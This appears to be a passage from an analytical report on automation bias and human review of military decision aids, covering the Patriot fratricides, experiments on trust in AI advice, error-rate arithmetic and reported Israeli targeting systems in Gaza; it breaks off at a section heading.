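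The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The system recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit instruments may not have displayed it.

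The battery's crew could check very little. They queried the aircraft by IFF and got no answer, but this was hardly independent evidence, because the software already counted a missing answer as a sign of a missile. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have shown them the Tornado was friendly.

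The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits may die if the missile is real, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than false alarms or the particular threats in Iraq. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, which the board judged too weak to protect friendly aircraft. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

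### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready. Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed in early April. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

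The Patriot system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In that mode, his order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor turned on its seeker near the expected target, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead and hit it, killing the pilot.

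Hawley doesn't say exactly how long the Patriot crew had to decide, but he describes ballistic missile engagements as too fast and complex for people to control each step. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, but Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both losses and a third incident, in which a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The board's public summary says the F/A-18 was classified as a ballistic missile, whereas Hawley says the software had tracked something that wasn't there. In both accounts the software reported a missile where there was none, but the board cautions that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

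The board found three general weaknesses. The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the war in Iraq involved nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights.

A system can do very well against real threats and still endanger other aircraft. The board judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence because no ballistic missile it engaged caused damage or casualties. But the board also estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, a false alarm rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two false alarms.

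### Misread data and accepted errors

The crew of the Vincennes believed something different from the largely correct data in the ship's main system. In the Tornado shootdown, people accepted the software's wrong classification. The F/A-18 shootdown was mostly similar to the Tornado's, because the tactical director took a false track seriously, although he never meant to fire.

The two patterns call for different remedies. The airliner might have survived if the Vincennes's officers had relied more on their computer, and the Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had relied less on theirs. An instruction to trust or distrust the system would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Clearer displays and a habit of checking verbal reports against the source should help when people misread correct data. But when the software is wrong, a clearer display may only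 make the error more persuasive, and reviewers need independent evidence.

The Tornado shootdown fits the definition of automation bias, which experimenters have since measured under controlled conditions. The Vincennes case mostly does not, because the officers believed their colleagues over their instruments. The distinction isn't absolute, though, because the Vincennes's equipment made it easy to attribute the Mode II code, probably a genuine signal, to the wrong aircraft.

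### Interface, training or crew

Ding argues that accounts of both accidents focus too much on the people at the consoles and too little on how the military bought and designed the software. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, pushed in the 1970s for a display of how fast a contact was climbing or descending. RCA left it out, so operators had to work out the trend during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. Jaffe concedes that his managers had some sound objections, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading operators. He says the Navy reviewed the software specification in a single meeting of a few hours.

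Ding also cites a government audit of Aegis testing, which found that test crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks. The audit was based on interviews from before Flight 655 was shot down, so hindsight could not have shaped what the auditors were told.

Crist put more weight on the crew's role. He wrote that a quick look at the readout would have shown the air warfare adviser that the aircraft was climbing. With hindsight, he also thought that Rogers had weakened the team by moving his best air warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the old position and removed a second check on the reports. But Crist considered the move tactically sound and held that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this effect.

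Both explanations have some merit. Jaffe's indicator would have done little for an officer who never looked at his readout, but it could have made a difference on the large screen, where the senior officers were already looking. Crowe recommended exploring that option, and Fogarty wanted the Navy to investigate making the IFF display follow the selected aircraft automatically. Both officers found that Aegis had not malfunctioned, but they also saw that a different design could have made the mistakes less likely.

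The evidence against blaming the crews is stronger in the Patriot cases. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but he writes that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army relied on that mode, cut operators' training and staffed the system with less experienced crews. Much of the remaining training consisted of rote drills. Hawley also faults the Army's development process for letting users try out a design only when it is too late to change much. Ding makes this process his main explanation, and the long-known IFF problem supports him. However, training and design are hard to separate, because better-trained operators would still have had one minute to question a faulty classification.

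*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies a similar argument to newer military AI. It calls brittleness and opacity design problems rather than operator problems, and contends that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. The Patriot record only partly supports this. Commanders changed how crews used the system during the war, but the standby rule did not prevent the next death. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own. This stopped further mistakes, but it also largely took Patriot out of action because, as Hawley notes, missile attacks often develop too quickly for crews to ask permission.

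The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions. Hawley shares that aim but is less hopeful about it. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within a minute, and he argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He would keep automatic mode, since too much human involvement could be fatal when many missiles arrive at once, but he wants operators who know from experience when the system tends to fail. The Army has since taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley thinks the courses are still too short and that operators change jobs too soon to become proficient.

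### What applies to aids that learn

Some of these problems don't depend on how the software reaches its answer. A crew with one minute and no outside information can do little to check a classification, whether it comes from written rules or a neural network. Fixed rules can also suffer from something like distribution shift. Hawley reports that Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where mistakes were much more likely.

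The standby rule is an especially useful precedent for adaptive aids, although it involved no retraining. A change in procedure gave a familiar order a new effect, and the tactical director overlooked the change. A new threshold or model could similarly change the meaning of an alert that operators have learned to interpret.

Accidents are much easier to investigate when a system uses fixed logic. The British board could identify which criteria the Tornado had met and how they should have been narrower. A learned classifier may have no list of criteria to inspect. Investigators would need the exact version of the model, its settings and the data it received. Retraining might remove the error they found but introduce another, so earlier test results would no longer be reliable.

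The accidents also don't illustrate some hazards of newer aids. Cruz and colleagues consider what happens when two AI systems disagree and one chooses the wrong action as a result. They also warn of algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of a system's advice, which is the opposite of what happened with the Tornado. The crews in these shootdowns thought they were about to be attacked. Staff who plan a strike days ahead face less immediate danger and have more time to check, so the shootdowns are a weaker guide to their mistakes.

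A few disasters also cannot show how often people catch such errors, because investigators rarely study the launches that a careful operator prevented. Hawley does report that incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script. Retraining an adaptive aid is also an upgrade, so it could cause the same problem.

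## Experiments on how people use correct and incorrect AI advice

Accident investigators mostly see the errors that nobody caught. In an experiment, researchers choose when the advice is wrong, so they can also count the errors people catch and the correct advice they reject. In the few experiments on military tasks, some people followed wrong advice from software, but military participants were often wary of the software, sometimes so wary that they ignored correct advice.

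### The nine-country aircraft experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

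Participants practised five times with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In eight of the nine conditions, a "team member" then recommended an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. In the ninth condition, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

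People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. But when the adviser was still being tested, they changed their answer more often for the AI than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a partly tested algorithm to a person who hasn't finished training.

The best-known result is that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The predicted chance of switching was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% as the index increased, and fell to 16% at the top. For familiarity alone, which means things like having read about AI in the news, it rose from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect,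 in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These differences are modest, and the top of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions on AI fully correctly. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because the change may be from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser, so the peak in switching doesn't by itself demonstrate automation bias.

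Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made after AI advice were for the better at low levels of AI background, compared with nearly 70% at high levels. This suggests that knowledge of AI may help people choose which advice to follow, although people with more of it may also differ in other ways.

### West Point cadets and civilians

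In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

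The civilians over-trusted the AI more than the cadets did. When it was wrong, civilians switched to its answer 18.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3%) and cadets 8.3% of the time (4.4 to 12.1%). These rates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background.

The real gap between the two groups may be wider, because when a participant's first answer was already wrong, wrong advice agreed with it and could not cause a switch. This probably happened more often to the civilians, who got 52% of the practice rounds right, against 77% for the cadets. If first answers were right as often as practice answers, wrong advice led the civilians to abandon roughly 35% of their correct answers and the cadets roughly 11%.

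The evidence on under-trust is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report almost equal rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and conclude that the cadets were no better at accepting good advice. But this measure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms. The comparison of wrong advice does not have this problem, because switching to a wrong answer is an error however the other rounds are counted.

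Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but don't claim to have proved it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. In the adjusted model, neither AI background nor practice scores clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets' lower error rate could be due to selection, general military training or lessons on AI.

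### Experiments with other military personnel

The largest military experiment found too little trust in software rather than too much. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a targeting aid already in use. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

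That is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. However, the study compares two sources of advice, and people could trust both too much. A lower approval rate is an error only if the rejected strikes were lawful and well founded. Shereshevsky calls for caution because this is a single study.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers acted as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software. The trainees fired by clicking a mouse, and were allowed to do so only if they positively identified hostile intent.

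Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect. The trainees had room to improve. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply that in one set of clips trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle and only about 29% of the time when he had a camera. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this may have led them to rely on their own eyes. With 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

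In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College reports an October 2023 experiment with more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They rated their trust in imaginary military AI systems whose features varied at random, which let Lushenko estimate how much each feature mattered. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Moving from the fewest civilian deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none.

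Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The officers' answers show that they have conditions for trusting AI, but not that they would apply them. An officer who reports distrusting fully autonomous systems on a questionnaire could still approve a recommendation because there is no time to check it. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

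### What a task without real stakes can show

Experiments like these isolate causes well. If two groups see the same aircraft and the same advice, and only the label "AI" or "human analyst" differs, the label explains any difference in their answers beyond chance. The experiments are a much poorer guide to how often officers in a headquarters would accept wrong advice.

No one is killed if a participant makes the wrong choice, and the West Point cadets, who typically finished in 12 minutes, got a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. It is unclear how real stakes would change people's behaviour. They might check more carefully, or they might be glad to share the blame. Dobos and colleagues call the latter "moral buffering": if a strike goes wrong, someone who followed the system can feel less responsible than someone who relied on personal judgement.

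The aircraft task also made review easier than it often is. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst who receives a list of suspected fighters sees the machine's output first. In the rounds used to measure errors, participants could check the advice by looking at the picture. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing to check their system's advice against. The experiment left out errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software raised no alarm.

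Finally, about half of the recommendations were wrong, and participants used the aid for only ten rounds. A real aid might be right for weeks before it makes a serious mistake, and by then people may have stopped checking for one. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always transfer to another, and reassuring results may not transfer either. For example, a cadet who can recognise a tail fin may not be able to tell whether a pattern of phone calls identifies someone as a fighter.

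### How the errors combine

The effect of review on a yes-or-no decision depends on three rates. The aid is wrong at rate *e*. The reviewer accepts wrong advice at rate *a* and rejects right advice at rate *r*. A final decision can be wrong because the reviewer accepted wrong advice, which happens in *e* × *a* of all cases, or rejected right advice, which happens in (1 − *e*) × *r* of them. So:

combined error rate = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

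The table applies this to two imaginary aids. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real system.

| | First aid | Second aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's own error rate (*e*) | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong advice accepted (*a*) | 80% | 95% |
| Right advice rejected (*r*) | 5% | 2% |
| Combined error rate | 12.5% | about 3.9% |
| Number of decisions | 50 | 1,000 |
| Errors from accepting wrong advice | 4 | 19 |
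| Errors from rejecting right advice | about 2 | about 20 |
| Total wrong decisions | about 6 | about 39 |

In both cases the reviewer makes more mistakes than the aid would have made alone. The second aid is far more accurate, and its combined error rate is less than a third of the first one's. But staff use it for 20 times as many decisions, so total errors rise from about 6 to about 39. A military that reported only the error rate would show a clear improvement even though mistakes were harming more people.

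Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer stops more wrong recommendations than right ones:

*e* × (1 − *a*) > (1 − *e*) × *r*

This condition is hard to meet when the aid is accurate. An aid that errs 10% of the time gives nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. The first reviewer rejects 20% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice, a ratio of only four. With an aid that errs 2% of the time, the ratio must exceed 49, and the second reviewer's ratio is 2.5.

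Militaries may still be right to keep the reviewer, because the formula treats all errors as equally bad, and killing a family because of a wrong recommendation is usually much worse than passing up a legitimate target. Suppose the first aid recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewer stops 20 of the wrong ones but also rejects 45 of the 900 right ones. Review is then worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed target, which most people would accept. With the second aid, the reviewer stops only one wrongful strike per 1,000 recommendations and rejects about 20 legitimate ones, so a wrongful strike would have to be about 20 times as bad. Many people would accept that too, but they should know that review then provides little protection.

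If officers without an aid would get 20% of these decisions wrong, the first aid and its reviewer are an improvement at 12.5%, even though the aid alone would have done better still. This is a realistic possibility, since Lushenko cites research in which human-machine teams did worse than the better of the two alone. The formula assumes that rejecting wrong advice produces the right answer. That is true for a yes-or-no question, but a commander who rejects a bad plan may choose another bad plan.

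### Why people miss the errors of an accurate aid

More accurate software can make people less likely to catch its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Part of the reason is that deferring becomes sensible as the aid becomes more accurate. Suppose an officer judges 90% of cases correctly without help, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. If the aid is right only 80% of the time, she should usually trust herself when they disagree. If it is right 98% of the time, then in 1,000 cases she will be right and the aid wrong in 18, while the aid will be right and she wrong in 98. She can't tell these disagreements apart, so her best policy is to always defer, provided the two kinds of error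 are equally serious. She will then accept all 20 of the aid's mistakes, including those in the 18 cases she had judged correctly.

Checking also becomes less rewarding. If a full check takes ten minutes and the aid errs once in 50 cases, an officer will spend an average of more than eight hours checking to find one error. Most checks will confirm what the screen showed, and a busy officer will be tempted to shorten them. The very short reviews that journalists have reported from Gaza would leave no time for a full check.

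The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Developers tend to fix obvious mistakes first, and a vehicle under camouflage netting can fool both the software and the person looking at the same image. If the officer and the aid tend to misjudge the same images, she will catch fewer of its errors than calculated.

An accurate aid can still be the better choice, because someone who accepts everything from an aid with a 2% error rate makes fewer mistakes than the first reviewer in the table. The problem arises in safety cases that count the reviewer as a separate safeguard, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves than they did in an early trial. To do better than a very accurate aid, a reviewer needs information about when the aid fails, or evidence that the aid did not use.

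### Training, explanations and displayed confidence

The West Point result is the best evidence that military education might help people use AI advice well. The nine-country survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm if it makes people confident before they understand the technology's limits. But none of these experiments assigned people to training at random. The content of the training also matters. The Army, for example, had taught the Patriot crews to trust their system. A general warning costs less than a course, but the Australian trainees who received one seem to have ignored correct labels along with incorrect ones, which avoids automation bias but makes the aid useless.

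In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between advice from software and advice from human officers, and according to the abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

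Both results may be right, because an explanation can make people accept more advice of every kind. Suppose that, for the first decision aid in the table, explanations cut the share of right advice that people reject from 5% to 2% but raise the share of wrong advice they accept from 80% to 95%. The combined error rate falls from 12.5% to 11.3%, but out of every 1,000 recommendations, people accept 95 wrong ones instead of 80. Researchers who test explanations therefore have to report the two kinds of error separately, and they can't treat higher approval as a sign of success in itself.

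**Displayed confidence.** Participants in the aircraft experiments were told how thoroughly developers had tested the adviser. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians made almost no distinction. In the full nine-country sample, the description mattered mainly to people who already had above-average trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Responding to the description was sensible, but it could not help anyone find the errors, because the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description.

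A separate confidence score for each case could be more useful, though none of these experiments tested one. Suppose an aid makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 200 cases as doubtful, including 15 of the errors. Reviewers could concentrate on those 200, where 7.5% of the advice is wrong, but they would probably pay less attention to the other 800, where five errors remain. Such scores can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, and they would then direct reviewers away from the cases that most need checking.

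**Independent checking.** According to the same review by Romeo and Conti, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. An aid could, for instance, prompt the analyst for a judgement before showing its own, as in the aircraft task. This remedy is plausible because it addresses the main weakness of review, but it takes time. At ten minutes each, 1,000 independent checks would fill about 21 eight-hour shifts, and a headquarters that bought the software to work faster may be unwilling to staff them.

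## Target recommendation systems in Gaza

Israeli forces used software to suggest targets in Gaza as early as 2021. They reportedly relied on it far more after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings as targets. Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to be militants, and Where's Daddy reportedly alerts officers when a tracked person comes home.

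Nadibaidze and colleagues note that most public information about the three systems comes from two sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Both publications rely heavily on unnamed officers. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledge Gospel and Lavender but reject the officers' account of how staff used them. The IDF's published description of its tools does not mention Where's Daddy.

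### Buildings, people and homes

Accounts of Gospel's basic function mostly agree. An IDF statement (2024, updated October 2026) describes a tool that combines separate datasets and points analysts to objects that may have a military link to an armed group. Israeli intelligence draws on sources including satellite images, intercepted communications, human sources and captured documents. Under IDF rules, an analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In +972 reporting quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues, an insider described a hastier process in which staff worked through a checklist and superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

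The two sides disagree much more about Lavender. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked directly with AI targeting tools during the war. They said that Lavender processes surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scores almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be an active militant. Developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searches for people with similar characteristics. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics that such a machine could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones or addresses.

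The IDF instead calls Lavender a general-purpose database for organising and cross-referencing existing intelligence, a task that would not require scoring anyone. It says an entry in the database can't by itself justify treating someone as a target.

A 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Israel's Unit 8200 gives some support to the account of a scoring system. He described software that learned from lists of known militants and rated other people by how closely they resembled those militants. According to Abraham, he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," and added that people make the final decisions. The lecture shows that the unit had a ranking tool, first used in 2021, but not that the tool was Lavender. Nadibaidze and colleagues think his description resembles Where's Daddy, although rating people by their likeness to militants is closer to what the officers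 said about Lavender.

According to the officers, Where's Daddy tracks many people at once and sends an alert when one of them enters his family's home. Nadibaidze and colleagues infer that it uses mobile phone locations, as well as lists from other systems. Where's Daddy could therefore accurately locate a man whom Lavender had listed by mistake.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The officers told Abraham that in earlier wars, staff had individually investigated a few dozen senior militants before the army bombed them at home. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing, including tens of thousands of junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked. Until then, Lavender had been an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90% identified someone affiliated with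 Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

One senior officer, "B.", said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that the target was a man. The military wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check could not catch the error B. called the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Commanders still had to consider the expected civilian deaths before a strike. The IDF told Abraham that an analyst must independently verify every target, and it denied that a kill list existed.

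The officers said Lavender had marked 37,000 people at its peak. Reviewing them all at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would have required about 26 analysts working eight hours a day for a month. Ten minutes might still be too short for a proper investigation, but an army of Israel's size could have found 26 analysts, so lack of time alone does not explain the 20-second checks. Another officer defended the short checks as a choice, saying that it was not worth investing "manpower and time" in a junior militant and that the army accepted the resulting mistakes.

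Shandler and colleagues found Israeli personnel wary of software's advice. The officers in Abraham's report said the army had told them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order, which left them much less room for such caution. Following that instruction differs from automation bias, and training the officers to be more sceptical would have helped little while it was in force.

### What a 10% error rate is a share of

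An error rate depends on the group it is measured over. Suppose, hypothetically, that a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians. A system that flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians would flag 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians. Civilians would then make up about 26% of the 36,700 people flagged, even though the system flags only 1% of all civilians.

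| Error | Number of people | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 9,700 | 970,000 civilians | 1% |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 30,000 fighters | 10% |
| Adults wrongly classified | 12,700 | 1,000,000 adults | 1.3% |
| Civilians among those flagged | 9,700 | 36,700 people flagged | 26% |

A developer could truthfully advertise this system as almost 99% accurate, although more than a quarter of the people on its list are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to one, so even a small error rate among them puts many civilians on the list. A check that removes only women would help somewhat. If half of the flagged civilians were women and reviewers caught every one, 4,850 civilian men would remain, or 15% of the shortened list. In terms of the combined error rate, reviewers would still be accepting all the wrong advice about men.

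The 10% error rate that Abraham reports for Lavender is the share of flagged people who were wrongly identified, because staff sampled the system's own results. This is the most relevant kind of error rate for someone on the list. Applied to 37,000 people, it would mean about 3,700 wrong identifications. But if the sample contained 300 names, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 7 to 13%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

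It is also unclear what the reviewers counted as correct. Abraham says in one passage that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that 10% of the targets did not belong to its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so many people had some connection to it without fighting. In the hypothetical example, suppose 4,000 of the 9,700 flagged civilians are police officers and rescue workers. If reviewers count them as operatives, the measured error rate falls from 26% to 16%, even though the list has not changed.

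The 10% identification error rate also excludes bystanders killed in strikes. A strike that kills a correctly identified fighter and ten of his relatives counts as having no identification error.

### Lower thresholds, looser labels and higher limits

The army could change whom it attacked without rewriting Lavender's code, most simply by lowering the threshold. B. told Abraham that on days when too few people had a high enough score, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at staff to bring more targets. He said the number of people marked changed all the time, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative had added police and civil defence workers to those marked.

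A lower threshold usually adds worse matches than those already on the list. Suppose that in the hypothetical territory, a lower threshold raises the share of fighters found from 90% to 95% and the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 1% to 3%. The system now flags 28,500 fighters and 29,100 civilians, so 51% of the people on the list are civilians. Of the 20,900 added names, 1,500 are fighters and 19,400, or 93%, are civilians. An officer who still relied on the original test would expect only 26% of the added names to be civilians.

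The reported check of Lavender has the same limitation. Its 90% result applied to the threshold and data at the time. If staff later lowered the threshold, they needed another sample, ideally one drawn only from the newly added people. The result could also become out of date even if the threshold stayed the same. Another officer said that Gazans constantly changed phones during the war, lost them or passed them to relatives. Software that had correctly linked a phone to a militant in September could be tracking somebody else in November, which is an example of distribution shift.

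Training labels can have a similar effect. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. If so, the model learned to associate some civilian patterns of communication with militancy and could flag other civilians who shared them. The source was describing the system's initial training, but retraining it on a broader or narrower set of labels would also change the list, even if the code stayed the same.

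Limits on civilian deaths affect whether the army may strike a target once he has been identified. Two officers told Abraham that the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. B. said that the limit had dropped to five after the first week and later risen again. Another officer, "A.", gave the example of one operative at home with ten civilians. A limit of 15 would permit that strike and a limit of five would not, although Lavender's score for the man would be the same. The officers said that the army had several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths when targeting senior commanders.

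Staff also determined whom Where's Daddy tracked by entering lists of people. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he told Abraham. Testing the tracking software would not have revealed this change, and a rule requiring approval only for new software versions would not have covered it.

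### Whether the software decided

Critics argue that the systems helped to replace individual judgement with the mass production of targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, notes that the army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. The daily rate was therefore at least about three times as high. He contends that when staff approve thousands of targets in seconds, a human signature is a very poor guide to who dies or why. He also argues that more accurate weapons and software can increase deaths if an army attacks more often because of them.

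Defenders say the tools organise information while people identify targets and decide on strikes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe the use of Gospel and Lavender as only a very preliminary part of targeting. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that such tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. B. also preferred the software in one respect, trusting a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

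The IDF is probably right that Lavender did not formally decide whom to kill, since even its critics describe people who approved the strikes. But that would be true even if approval involved only the reported 20-second check. The IDF also says that analysts must investigate each suggestion independently and that commanders must assess civilian harm for each strike rather than for a whole category. The officers describe almost no investigation and a fixed limit on civilian harm for all strikes on junior operatives. Both accounts could be true if the rules required more than the officers did in the first weeks. The IDF statement refers to regulations "in force", but it does not establish which exceptions commanders allowed in October 2023.

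Space War observes that even if Lavender is merely a database of supposed Hamas members, it is effectively a list of potential targets, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target. The IDF was more eager to advertise its software earlier in the war. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military said it was using AI to select many targets in real time. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an Israeli colonel who said that AI had for the first time let the IDF assemble targets faster than it attacked them. These statements don't show that analysts skipped their checks, but they make it hard to believe that the tools only made old files easier to search.

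In the officers' account, people made many of the most consequential choices, including the decisions to bomb junior operatives in their homes, to use unguided bombs against them, to accept high civilian losses and to shorten the checks. This supports the defenders' argument that policy determined the outcome, but not their argument that the software made the process more careful, because the army reportedly used the time saved to attack more people.

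### What later evidence adds

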